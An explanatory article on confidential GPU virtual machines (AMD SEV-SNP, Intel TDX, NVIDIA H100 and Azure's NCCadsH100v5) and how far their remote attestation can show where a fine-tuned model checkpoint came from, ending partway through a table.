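# What cloud confidential GPU virtual machines attest about a training run

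## What is a confidential GPU virtual machine, and what would a customer want it to prove?

A cloud virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a provider's server. The provider runs a program called the hypervisor, which divides the physical processor, memory and devices among several customers, and each customer installs an operating system as they would on their own machine. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the memory and isolates it from the hypervisor and the rest of the provider's software. A confidential GPU virtual machine adds a graphics processor with its own protected mode, which makes it usable for training AI models. The protected area on either chip is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Both chips can sign a record of the hardware and software they started with, and producing and checking these records is called remote attestation.

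The operator of an ordinary virtual machine can read and change everything in it. According to Intel, the hypervisor and host operating system have full access to the machine's memory. They need much of that access to do their job, since the hypervisor decides which physical memory each customer gets. But the same access lets the hypervisor copy the memory, extract encryption keys from it or alter running code. Providers limit the risk with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. These are administrative controls and don't change the architecture, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology, adds that a software bug, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump could expose a customer's data without the customer noticing.

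### How the processor shuts the operator out

AMD's technology is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). A controller on the processor die, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random key for each virtual machine. Encryption engines in the memory controller encrypt the machine's private data before it reaches the memory chips, so a hypervisor that reads those chips gets ciphertext. The processor also encrypts the contents of its registers each time control passes from the guest (the customer's system) to the hypervisor.

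Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from replacing a page of the guest's memory with an old copy or a different page, because the hypervisor still chooses which physical page stands behind each guest address. SEV-SNP addresses this with a reverse map table, which records, for each 4 KB page, its owner and the guest address where it belongs. If the hypervisor assigns a new page to an address the guest already uses, the hardware clears that page's "validated" bit in the table, and only the guest can set it again. The guest's next read of that address then triggers an exception. Because the guest had already accepted that address, it can conclude that the hypervisor has tampered with the mapping, and stop. The intended guarantee, according to AMD (2020), is that a virtual machine reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote or gets an exception.

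Intel's counterpart is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), which also uses memory encryption. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes the TDX module, software that runs in its own processor mode between the host and the guest and manages their separation. Under both technologies, the guest marks some memory pages as shared to exchange data with disks, networks and other devices, and it must protect the data on those pages by other means.

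The operator can still refuse to run the virtual machine and can learn something from the timing of the guest's activity. It also has physical possession of the server. Asad and colleagues note that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too, so the SEV-SNP threat model awkwardly treats that company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it holds the hardware. That trust matters because researchers have demonstrated practical attacks through the memory bus, including TEE.Fail and Battering RAM.

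### One challenge, from request to verdict

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and rents a confidential GPU virtual machine to fine-tune it (train it further) on private data. The company then delivers the resulting checkpoint, a saved file of model weights, to a client. The client wants to know where the checkpoint came from, but the company does not want to hand over its data.

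The client can begin by asking for attestation of the machine. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual names for the parties. The virtual machine is the attester. A verifier checks the evidence it produces, and a relying party acts on the verdict. Here the relying party is the client, but in other settings it is often a server that releases a decryption key only to a machine that passes.

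Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* goes through most of the exchange on an Intel machine. The exchange starts with a nonce, a fresh random value that is 64 bytes long here. The tutorial generates the nonce on the virtual machine for demonstration, but in the running example the client or its verifier would have to choose it, since otherwise the company could present an old answer. Software in the guest passes the nonce to the TDX module, which puts it into a report next to the machine's measurements. A measurement is a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of a component such as the firmware or the kernel, and it changes if the component changes at all.

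Only the same physical machine can authenticate that report. A small protected program there, the Quoting Enclave, therefore checks it and converts it into a signed "quote" that anyone can verify from outside. The quote is the evidence. (On SEV-SNP the Secure Processor signs the report directly, with a key that depends on a secret in the chip and on the versions of its firmware.)

The verifier then checks the signature against Intel's certificates, checks that none of the certificates has been revoked, and compares the nonce with the one it sent. If these checks pass, a genuine Intel processor signed the quote after the verifier sent its challenge. To establish which firmware the virtual machine runs, the verifier also needs a reference value, which is the hash the firmware should have, published and signed by the firmware's maker. Google publishes signed reference values for its own virtual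 firmware, and the tutorial's tool fetches the one that corresponds to the hash in the quote and compares the two.

A verifier that acts for someone else then issues a signed verdict called an attestation token, usually a JSON Web Token with named fields. The relying party, here the client, checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rules to the fields. RFC 9334 describes two ways the token can reach the client. In the passport model, the company's machine obtains the token and presents it to the client, so the company and the client must agree on a verifier. In the background-check model, the client receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it has chosen.

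### What the machine measures, and when

The earliest measurement comes before the virtual machine executes anything. On SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor hashes the layout and initial contents of the guest's memory, which include the virtual firmware, into a single launch measurement. On TDX, the TDX module takes a similar measurement and stores it in a register named MRTD. Neither value changes during the virtual machine's lifetime.

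A bootloader, a kernel and ordinary programs load after that. Each stage of the boot hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule for adding, where MR is the measurement register and ∥ means joining two strings end to end:

MR_new = hash(MR_old ∥ hash(measured data))

Software can extend such a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every input and on their order. In an example from Google Cloud, the register starts at zero, and the firmware extends it with its own version, then a code for the confidential-computing technology in use, then a separator. The final value begins with a0b5ff33 for SEV, the older AMD technology, and with 50597a27 for SEV-SNP on the same firmware version, although the inputs differ by only one byte.

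The hash alone does not reveal what went into it, so the guest keeps an event log. The verifier replays the log through the formula and, if the result matches the signed register, can then read the individual entries.

TDX has four of these registers, the run-time measurement registers or RTMRs. SEV-SNP has none beyond the launch measurement, so a machine of that type needs another place for its later boot measurements. The common answer is a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version of the security chip in many PCs. A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers, or PCRs, which follow the same extend rule. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what goes where on its machines:

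| Register | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| SEV-SNP launch measurement | Virtual firmware, structure of certain memory pages, initial state of each virtual processor |
| MRTD (TDX) | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR[0] | Firmware configuration, including Secure Boot settings |
| RTMR[1] | Bootloader |
| RTMR[2] | Kernel and its command line |
| RTMR[3] | Whatever the user's software adds |
| PCR 4 | Bootloader, in the vTPM |
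| PCR 7 | Secure Boot policy: which signers' software may boot |
| PCRs 8 and 9 | Commands the bootloader executes and files it reads |
| PCR 10 | Kernel integrity measurements |

Where the vTPM runs determines whom the customer must trust. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) places it typically in the hypervisor, where the operator controls it, so the customer must trust the operator for its measurements of the kernel. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes an alternative in which the vTPM runs inside the encrypted virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system, and the SEV-SNP report attests to the vTPM. The customer must then trust whoever wrote that privileged layer.

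### A state at one moment, and a name for each component

A nonce shows that the processor signed the evidence recently, but not that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues observe that the values may date from long before the signature, for instance from boot, and that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence. An SEV-SNP guest can request a new report at any time, but a report from the thirtieth day of a training run contains the same launch measurement as one from the first day, even though the machine has changed since launch. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) makes this point about full virtual machines, whose kernels, drivers and user programs load at runtime.

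A host can replace even the TDX module, the protective layer itself, while virtual machines are running, so a TDX quote carries two version fields, one for the module at launch and one for the current module. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation in its release notes for confidential GPUs. Regular checks reduce the time a change can go unnoticed, but a boot measurement will not show a program that someone starts an hour after boot.

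A matching hash identifies a component but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If an image contains a backdoor, attestation will still correctly report the image's hash. Somebody has to have examined the component itself, which outsiders may be unable to do if its source is closed. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, found that customers could not reproduce the launch measurement of Azure's firmware because its source was closed. "Known firmware" can therefore mean that independent people have read and rebuilt it, or only that its maker has signed its measurement.

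### Seven things the client might want to know

The company could also support its account of the checkpoint with statistical tests or cryptographic proofs, both of which *Training Witnesses* (2026) reviews. Statistical tests on models and their checkpoints can usually show only that particular data was used, which does little to help a client who worries that other data was used too. Cryptographic proofs certify the training computation, but they require a lot of computation, and some work only for tiny models. Confidential hardware is attractive because it can run the ordinary training program on a model of useful size. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for documenting how a model was made, therefore combines hardware-backed security with provenance records.

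A provenance claim is a statement about where a checkpoint came from. The client's question breaks down into seven of them:

1. The CPU and GPU are genuine and in confidential mode.
2. They run known firmware.
3. The virtual machine runs a known operating system and GPU driver.
4. It runs a known training program with known settings. A company could boot an approved system and then start a different script, or the right script with a different learning rate.
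5. The program used known data and known starting weights. The approved script will train on whatever files it finds.
6. The whole run took place under these conditions. A run might begin on the attested machine and finish somewhere else.
7. This checkpoint is the output of that run. The company could do everything else properly and send the client another file.

Each claim after the first can be false even if all the earlier ones are true at the moment of the check. Launch and boot measurements provide evidence about the first three claims, and the GPU supplies separate evidence for its own part. The measurements cover the training program only if a trustworthy component hashes the program and its settings and extends a register with the hash before the program starts. The standard boot sequence does not record the data, the length of the run or the output file. Omitting the data is a serious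 gap, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

AMD and Intel designed SEV-SNP and TDX to protect a tenant from its cloud provider, and AMD's threat model treats the virtual machine itself as fully trusted. In the running example, however, the client's doubts are about the tenant, the company that administers the guest. The company can start any program there after boot, and can extend RTMR[3] with the hash of a dataset it never used. The hardware prevents it from erasing earlier entries but doesn't check whether new ones are true, because a measurement register only stores what other software sends it. For claims 4 to 7, the client therefore needs a reason to trust the software that makes the entries, and a guest in which the company cannot bypass that software.

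## What does an H100's attestation report cover?

The processor's measurements describe the virtual machine but not the attached GPU, so NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation server GPU, signs its own report. NVIDIA has published only parts of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

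### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent device identity key into fuses on each chip. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as NVIDIA's.

When the GPU starts, several small processors on the chip boot one after another, and each runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. Some of the firmware is stored in the VBIOS (video BIOS), in flash memory on the GPU board. The rest ships with NVIDIA's driver, so it comes from the virtual machine. The GPU then derives an attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, so changing that firmware would change the key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports.

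A chain of five certificates connects a report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the lowest two, for the attestation key and the device identity. The driver supplies the other three, which NVIDIA calls the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy instead. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.

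By this time the driver has opened a secure session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for authenticating devices, and a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from that secret for different engines, directions and levels of privilege. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a "bounce buffer", an area of shared memory that the host can also read. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there, and the receiver copies and decrypts it.

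To obtain a report, the verifier sends a nonce through the driver to the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier uses to fetch two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for each. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature on both files and compares the hashes in the report with the reference values. If any record differs from the permitted values, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

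A customer can start the whole check from inside the virtual machine with one command in NVIDIA's attestation software, or send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote verifier.

### The switch to "ready"

After a successful check, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is in this state. The attestation software can set it, but the user can also set it by hand, and Google Cloud's instructions include a one-line command for doing so after each reboot. A GPU in the ready state may therefore never have passed a check, so the client in the running example should ask for the signed verdict instead.

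The driver also has to stay loaded for the whole training run. Unloading it destroys the session keys, and the GPU cannot open a new session until a reset has wiped it (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA supplies a background program solely to keep the driver loaded. If the driver unloads during the run, the company has to reset the GPU and resume from a saved checkpoint.

### What the fields in the verdict mean

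The verifier puts its results into attestation tokens. NVIDIA's format has one overall token for the request and one for each device. The overall token contains a hash of the device claims, so the relying party can detect a substituted device token.

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields for each GPU. About two thirds of them record whether some step of the check succeeded, such as fetching a reference file or verifying its signature. The fields below are the most useful to a relying party:

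| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce used in the check |
| `hwmodel` and `ueid` | The GPU model and an identifier for the device |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The VBIOS version, for example 96.00.9F.00.01 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | The driver version, for example 550.90.07 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Expiry, validity and revocation status of the certificates behind the report |
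| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | Whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| `secboot` | Whether Secure Boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether the GPU's debug facilities are on |

The overall token also has a field, `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, that gives the combined result as true or false. The verifier chooses the reference files by the versions in the report, so a GPU with an old VBIOS can match the reference values for that VBIOS. A client who wants to exclude a version with a known flaw therefore has to check the version fields as well as the true-or-false result.

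### ON, OFF and DEVTOOLS

An H100 can run in three modes. With confidential mode OFF, host administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory, including the customer's data. With the mode ON, a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most registers, and the GPU encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine. The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that ON also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing.

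Developers need those counters to make their programs faster. DEVTOOLS mode reopens them for this purpose but keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers. A program runs much as it does in ON mode, so the person who started it may not notice the difference. The ready state is already set in DEVTOOLS mode, so the GPU accepts work without any attestation. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the attestation software clearly identifies a GPU in this mode, and the check fails.

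The relying party has to check the GPU's mode because someone else sets it. The setting is stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker on the host who changes the GPU's configuration, for instance through the server's management controller.

None of the 31 fields directly states the confidential computing (CC) mode, so a relying party has to infer it from the overall result, `measres`, and `dbgstat`. The company can check the mode by running a status command inside the virtual machine, which prints "CC status: ON". That output is of little use to the company's client because it is unsigned and the company could fake it.

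### What is missing from the report

The signed records cover NVIDIA's firmware and the GPU's configuration. One reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. No published field contains a hash of the programs that run on the GPU. A training run constantly launches these programs, which use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs. The GPU requires NVIDIA's signature on firmware, but it has to run any CUDA code the customer writes.

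The report also doesn't cover the training data or the model weights, which reach the GPU through the encrypted session long after the GPU has started. Encryption with the session keys can show that they came from the virtual machine and that nobody altered them on the way. But the GPU has no reference value to check a dataset against, so it would process a forbidden dataset like any other.

The report also has no field for how busy the GPU was. An H100 that has trained a model for thirty days can produce the same measurements as one that has been idle since boot. ON mode disables the performance counters, which might otherwise have provided this information.

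### Why the driver needs evidence from the CPU

An H100's attestation report does not verify the driver, even though it has a field for the driver version and NVIDIA provides a reference file for each driver release. The person who started the forum thread compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the guest's operating system, and the attestation check still passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

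The GPU can measure code loaded onto its own processors. It cannot measure the driver's kernel module, because the module stays in the virtual machine's memory, which the GPU cannot read. A modified module that passes the original firmware to the GPU therefore leaves both the GPU's measurements and the version field unchanged.

A tampered driver could expose or alter a training run's data and results. The driver negotiates the session secret and gives the CUDA software its keys. If it leaked those keys to the host, the host could decrypt the data and weights that pass through the bounce buffer. The driver also runs with full privileges in the guest, so it could replace training data before encryption or change results after decryption. The GPU would still accept its commands, because they would carry valid keys. The driver also blocks work before the ready state, and a modified one might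 let that work through. It could not forge the GPU's signature, because that requires the private attestation key.

In the running example, the company administers the guest and, because NVIDIA publishes the module's source, can recompile it as the forum user did. The client therefore needs the CPU-side evidence to cover the driver. The forum user proposed two Linux mechanisms for this. IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) hashes files as the system loads them and can extend a vTPM register with the results. dm-verity checks each block of a disk against hashes fixed in advance.

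Nertney and Mandakolathur expect the guest's kernel to check the driver's signature before loading the driver. That check is useful to the client only if the boot measurements show that it was switched on and whose signatures it accepted. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* likewise separates attestation of the GPU driver from attestation of the GPU device, and describes the device step as a check of the VBIOS. Intel's design for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs counts the software in the virtual machine, the host server and the GPU together as the attester.

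### How much outsiders could establish

Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on an eight-GPU H100 server with AMD processors, using NVIDIA driver releases 550 and 570. They attached one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. To test the firewall, they tried to read every register in the GPU's main control window from the host, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned a nonzero value.

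The firewall hides nearly everything, but NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining registers do, and the researchers could not determine whether any of them poses a risk.

They also found gaps in the protection of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of management commands but leaves their metadata readable, including the pointers to the next command. A hostile host could change these pointers so that commands run out of order, twice or not at all, which the researchers think may partly undermine the integrity of execution. On another path, they timed 4,394 transfers and found that blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so an observer might infer the size of a transfer. The signal that reports when GPU memory has been erased is also unprotected, and the host could tamper with it.

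The researchers disclosed these findings to NVIDIA. They did not demonstrate stealing a model or forging an attestation report. But the gaps they found are in software that NVIDIA released and signed, so a machine with those gaps would presumably still pass attestation.

The researchers could see least of the path that matters most for training, which carries data, weights and CUDA programs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. They could observe which keys this software fetched, but not how it used them, so they marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They call their account of how it probably works "reasoned speculation".

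It is unclear which part of the chip produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk attributed it to the on-chip Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents attribute it to another processor, SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. They are probably right, but the uncertainty shows how much a customer has to take on trust from NVIDIA. For the GPU, "known firmware" means only that NVIDIA has signed the expected hashes, which is the weaker of the term's two possible meanings.

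### The GPU report against the seven claims

The table assumes that the check passed and that the client has seen nothing from the CPU.

| Claim | Support from the GPU report alone |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Genuine CPU and GPU in confidential mode | Good for the GPU, none for the CPU |
| 2. Known firmware | GPU firmware matches NVIDIA's signed values; none for the virtual machine's firmware |
| 3. Known operating system and GPU driver | Only a driver version, which a modified driver can leave unchanged |
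| 4. Known training program and settings | None |
| 5. Known data and starting weights | None |
| 6. Whole run under these conditions | Only the GPU's state at one check |
| 7. Checkpoint is the output of the run | None |

The client can get somewhat more evidence for claim 6 by sending new challenges throughout the run. If the `ueid` stays the same and every check passes, the same GPU was in an acceptable state each time. The company could still have trained the model on a different machine while this GPU only answered challenges.

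## What does Azure attest?

A client has to collect the evidence from a confidential GPU machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in two parts. The AMD processor and a virtual TPM provide evidence about the virtual machine, and the H100 signs its own report.

### The machine on sale

Microsoft's list of confidential GPU sizes contains one family, the NCCadsH100v5 series, which pairs an AMD processor using SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100. According to Microsoft's *NCCads_H100_v5 sizes series*, the family has one size, with 40 processor cores, 320 GiB of memory and one H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 94 GB of GPU memory. The only operating system image on the list is Ubuntu 22.04 LTS. On 15 November 2023, Microsoft invited customers to sign up for the machine (*Preview*, 2023), and it has since become generally available.

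Azure does not support resizing this machine, moving it to another server while it runs, or memory-preserving updates, which pause a machine during host maintenance and keep its memory contents. Host maintenance can therefore interrupt a training run. The company in the running example would then resume from a saved checkpoint, on a rebooted machine with new evidence. A thirty-day run may span several boots, and the standard evidence does not connect the training before a restart with the training after it.

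Azure has Intel TDX machines and machines with Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's generation after Hopper, but Microsoft had announced no confidential GPU size with either by late November 2026. The TDX families that became generally available in February 2026 have no GPU, and Microsoft's 18 November post, *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*, describes improvements to those families but no GPU size. Azure is previewing machines with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors, but Microsoft's page about them doesn't mention confidential computing.

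*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a token format for Azure machines that combine TDX with confidential NVIDIA GPUs. The draft does not establish that such machines exist, because a token format can be written long before a machine uses it.

The other document, Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (17 November 2026), announces a technology preview on Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale NVIDIA system with 72 GPUs. The demonstration used one node with four GPUs and a minimal verifier running locally. It was a bare-metal design, in which the customer controls and must secure the host operating system. Microsoft describes this as a first step toward future offerings. Two days later, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows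 PCs* (Salvator, 2026) still described the two companies as "collaborating to extend" confidential computing to such systems.

### From AMD's signature to the boot registers

Azure uses a vTPM to record what loads after launch. The vTPM runs in the paravisor, Microsoft firmware that sits inside the encrypted virtual machine and has more privileges than the customer's operating system. *OpenHCL*, a Microsoft presentation by Oo, explains that the paravisor also emulates devices and interrupts. This lets Windows and older versions of Linux run on confidential hardware that they don't fully support.

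The paravisor's extra privilege is useful to the client. The company's full control of Ubuntu doesn't give it access to the paravisor's memory, so it can't extract the vTPM's signing key or write a false value into the registers that record the boot.

Microsoft's design document for guest attestation lists the pieces of evidence and how they connect. A client who receives all of them can check the chain in this order:

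1. AMD's certificates identify the key of a genuine AMD chip, and that key verifies the signature on the hardware report. The report contains the launch measurement, which covers the virtual firmware and the paravisor.
2. A block of text called the runtime claims accompanies the report. The client hashes the claims and compares the result with the report's `report_data` field. A match shows that nobody has changed the claims since the processor signed the report.
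3. The runtime claims contain the vTPM's public attestation key. The client uses it to verify a "quote", which is the vTPM's signed statement of its PCR values and includes the client's nonce.
4. The client replays the event log against those PCR values.

Azure also issues a certificate for the vTPM's key. A client who checks only this certificate relies on Microsoft's statement that the key belongs to a confidential machine. The hash in the AMD report provides separate evidence, because it ties the key to one launch on a genuine AMD processor.

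| Component | Builder | What vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | AMD | AMD's certificate for the chip |
| Virtual firmware and paravisor, including the vTPM | Microsoft | Measurement in the AMD-signed report |
| The vTPM's attestation key | Created inside Microsoft's paravisor | Hash in the AMD-signed report, and Azure's certificate |
| Bootloader and kernel | Canonical, for the Ubuntu image | PCR values signed by the vTPM |

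The client can do all this without Microsoft's verification service. Docs.rs' *Crate az_snp_vtpm* documents an open-source library for the first two steps. Its example checks AMD's certificates, the signature and the hash of the runtime claims, but does not compare the launch measurement with a reference value. The client has to add that comparison, because without it the example would accept a report from a genuine AMD chip that had started a different paravisor.

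*Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) tested attestation on Azure and three other clouds. On Azure, Suzaki obtained the evidence through the TPM device, while the other clouds offered AMD's own reporting interface. He also tried Azure's TDX machines, where all four RTMRs contained only zeros and the matching event log was unavailable. Azure evidently relies on the vTPM there too, so the client of a future TDX machine with a GPU could be just as dependent on the paravisor.

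One of Suzaki's results did not fit Microsoft's description. AMD's processors have four privilege levels inside a virtual machine, and level 0 is the most privileged. Microsoft puts the vTPM at level 0 and the guest operating system at level 2, but the report Suzaki obtained showed level 0. He suspected that the operating system actually ran at level 2. The report probably showed level 0 because the paravisor requests it on the guest's behalf, so it records the paravisor's level.

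Suzaki calls the vTPM on confidential machines "not trustful". He could not establish how well the clouds protect a vTPM's keys while the machine is off, though he did not demonstrate an attack. On Azure, that protection depends partly on Microsoft's own service. According to Microsoft, the service checks the hardware at each boot before it releases the keys that decrypt the vTPM's saved state and the system disk.

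### Can outsiders check the paravisor?

If the paravisor contained a backdoor, the vTPM could sign any PCR values, and AMD's signature would still be valid. The client therefore needs a reason to trust the paravisor.

Microsoft has published the source code of OpenHCL, a paravisor consisting of a Linux kernel and programs written in Rust (Perezvargas, *OpenHCL*, 2024). The security firm Quarkslab notes that anyone can build the OpenHCL image from source or download a finished one. The image's file format contains everything needed to launch a virtual machine and supports calculating the launch measurement. So in principle, an outsider could read the code, build it, calculate the measurement and look for the same value in an AMD report from Azure.

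That comparison works only if Azure runs a binary that outsiders can reproduce exactly from public source. *SoK* found that Azure's closed-source firmware does not allow this. The documentation for Constellation, software from Edgeless Systems for running clusters of confidential machines, likewise says that users have to trust this firmware, and that this would change once Azure provides reproducible firmware based on OpenHCL. Microsoft's design document doesn't identify a source version or build settings for the paravisor on a running machine.

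Without reproducible builds, a vendor can publish the hash of a malicious program as its reference value, and the program will pass the check (slides from a 2024 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference).

*SoK* argues that cloud providers' influence over attestation contradicts their claims to offer confidential computing, which is supposed to exclude the provider from the trusted parties. This objection is serious for a customer who wants to hide data from Microsoft, but less so for the client in the running example, who doubts the company that rents the machine. Microsoft is a third party with no obvious reason to help that company lie about a checkpoint. The client mainly needs the paravisor to have no flaws that would let the company tamper with the vTPM.

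### What an ordinary Ubuntu boot leaves in the registers

Microsoft's *What is guest attestation for confidential VMs?* describes the check as a way to help a customer confirm that the machine runs on the expected hardware with Secure Boot on, and to give a relying party evidence of the hardware. Microsoft's design document states that the PCRs follow the usual Linux and Windows conventions.

Suppose the company starts Ubuntu 22.04 with its default measurement settings and the common GRUB bootloader, then logs in and starts training:

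| Event | Register that changes |
| --- | --- |
| The firmware applies the Secure Boot policy | PCR 7 |
| The firmware starts the bootloader | PCR 4 |
| GRUB executes its commands and sets the kernel's command line | PCR 8 |
| GRUB reads the kernel and the initial file system | PCR 9 |
| Ubuntu starts its services from the main disk | None |
| Ubuntu loads the NVIDIA driver from the main disk | None |
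| The company runs `train.py` | None |
| The company stops it and runs it again with another learning rate | None |

A quote taken before the company logged in would contain the same PCR values as one taken midway through the second training run. The nonces would differ, so both quotes would be fresh, but neither would show whether any training had happened. To change this, the company would have to add a mechanism such as Linux's IMA.

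The NVIDIA driver is a partial exception because Ubuntu's kernel checks the driver's signature when Secure Boot is on. But an administrator can add a trusted key, so the client also has to find out which keys the machine accepts.

The runtime claims also include a `secure-boot` field. The processor signs a hash of that field without checking the setting, so the client relies on the paravisor to report it correctly. Suzaki found that Azure lets users change the Secure Boot setting on an existing machine, which is a good reason to check the field again after every restart. The `vmUniqueId` field identifies the virtual machine, so the client can use it to see whether two sets of evidence came from the same machine.

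The client should also check which registers a quote covers, because whoever requests the quote selects them. One of Microsoft's examples selects PCRs 15, 16 and 22. A quote of those three can be valid but contain nothing about the bootloader or kernel.

### Adding the customer's own data

Azure gives the company two ways to include information about a training run in the signed evidence. Microsoft's *Leverage virtual TPMs in Azure confidential VMs* describes how to hash a file and extend a PCR with the hash. The company could do this with the training script, its settings file and a list of dataset hashes, then request a quote that includes the client's nonce. The client can verify the quote on its own computer.

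Microsoft recommends PCR 23 for this kind of data. That register is a poor choice when the client distrusts the company, because the TPM specification for PCs lets software reset PCR 23 to zero without restarting the machine. The company could record one script, reset the register and record another. PCR 15 would be safer, since it keeps its entries until the next restart.

The other method uses the vTPM's small storage slots, called NV indexes. Azure reserves several of them, including these two:

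| Index | Size | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `0x01400001` | 2,600 bytes | The AMD report and the runtime claims |
| `0x01400002` | 64 bytes | Data the customer wants to include |

Software in the guest writes up to 64 bytes to the second index. The paravisor copies them into the `user_data` field of the runtime claims, and the hash of those claims goes into the report that the AMD processor signs. The company could, for example, fill the field with a 32-byte nonce from the client and the hash of a manifest, a file that lists the script, settings and data:

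user_data = nonce ∥ SHA-256(manifest)

The company would send the manifest with the evidence. The client would hash the manifest, then check that the first half of the field contains its nonce and the second half matches the hash.

According to Microsoft's how-to page, the machine generates the hardware report at boot. Data written later can appear in a signed report only if the paravisor requests a new one, and the existence of the `user_data` field implies that it does. In practice, a client can confirm that a report is new by checking that it contains the nonce from the client's challenge, because an earlier report could not contain it.

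Unlike a PCR, the NV index keeps no history, because each write replaces the previous one.

In both cases the company supplies the value. It could train a model elsewhere, copy the finished checkpoint to the machine, and write the checkpoint's hash to the index. The AMD signature would show only that software on this machine had supplied the hash.

### The GPU's evidence is separate

According to Microsoft's design document, the vTPM evidence covers the guest operating system, the virtual firmware and the paravisor. The document does not list the GPU, so a token that Microsoft's attestation service issues from this evidence does not cover the GPU.

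To attest the GPU, the company runs NVIDIA's attestation software inside the virtual machine. The software can check the evidence locally, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes, but the company could alter the result. The client therefore needs either the GPU's signed report or a remote verifier's token.

On its page about these Azure machines, Ubuntu promises cryptographic verification of both the CPU and GPU environments. This is correct, but the client has to perform two checks. If both use the same nonce, the client knows that both answers are recent, but not that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine, since the company could forward the challenge to a GPU elsewhere. Kostal and colleagues propose a token with a field for whether the components are bound together, but their draft covers TDX machines, and the Azure machine on sale uses SEV-SNP.

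### Azure's evidence against the seven claims

The table covers the case where the client has verified the AMD report, the GPU's evidence and a vTPM quote of the boot registers, and the company has added nothing of its own.

| Claim | Support from Azure's standard evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Genuine CPU and GPU in confidential mode | Good for each chip, but no proof that they belong to the same machine |
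| 2. Known firmware | Vouched for by Microsoft and NVIDIA; outsiders cannot rebuild Azure's paravisor |
| 3. Known operating system and GPU driver | Good for the bootloader and kernel; the driver depends on which signing keys the kernel accepts |
| 4. Known training program and settings | None |
| 5. Known data and starting weights | None |
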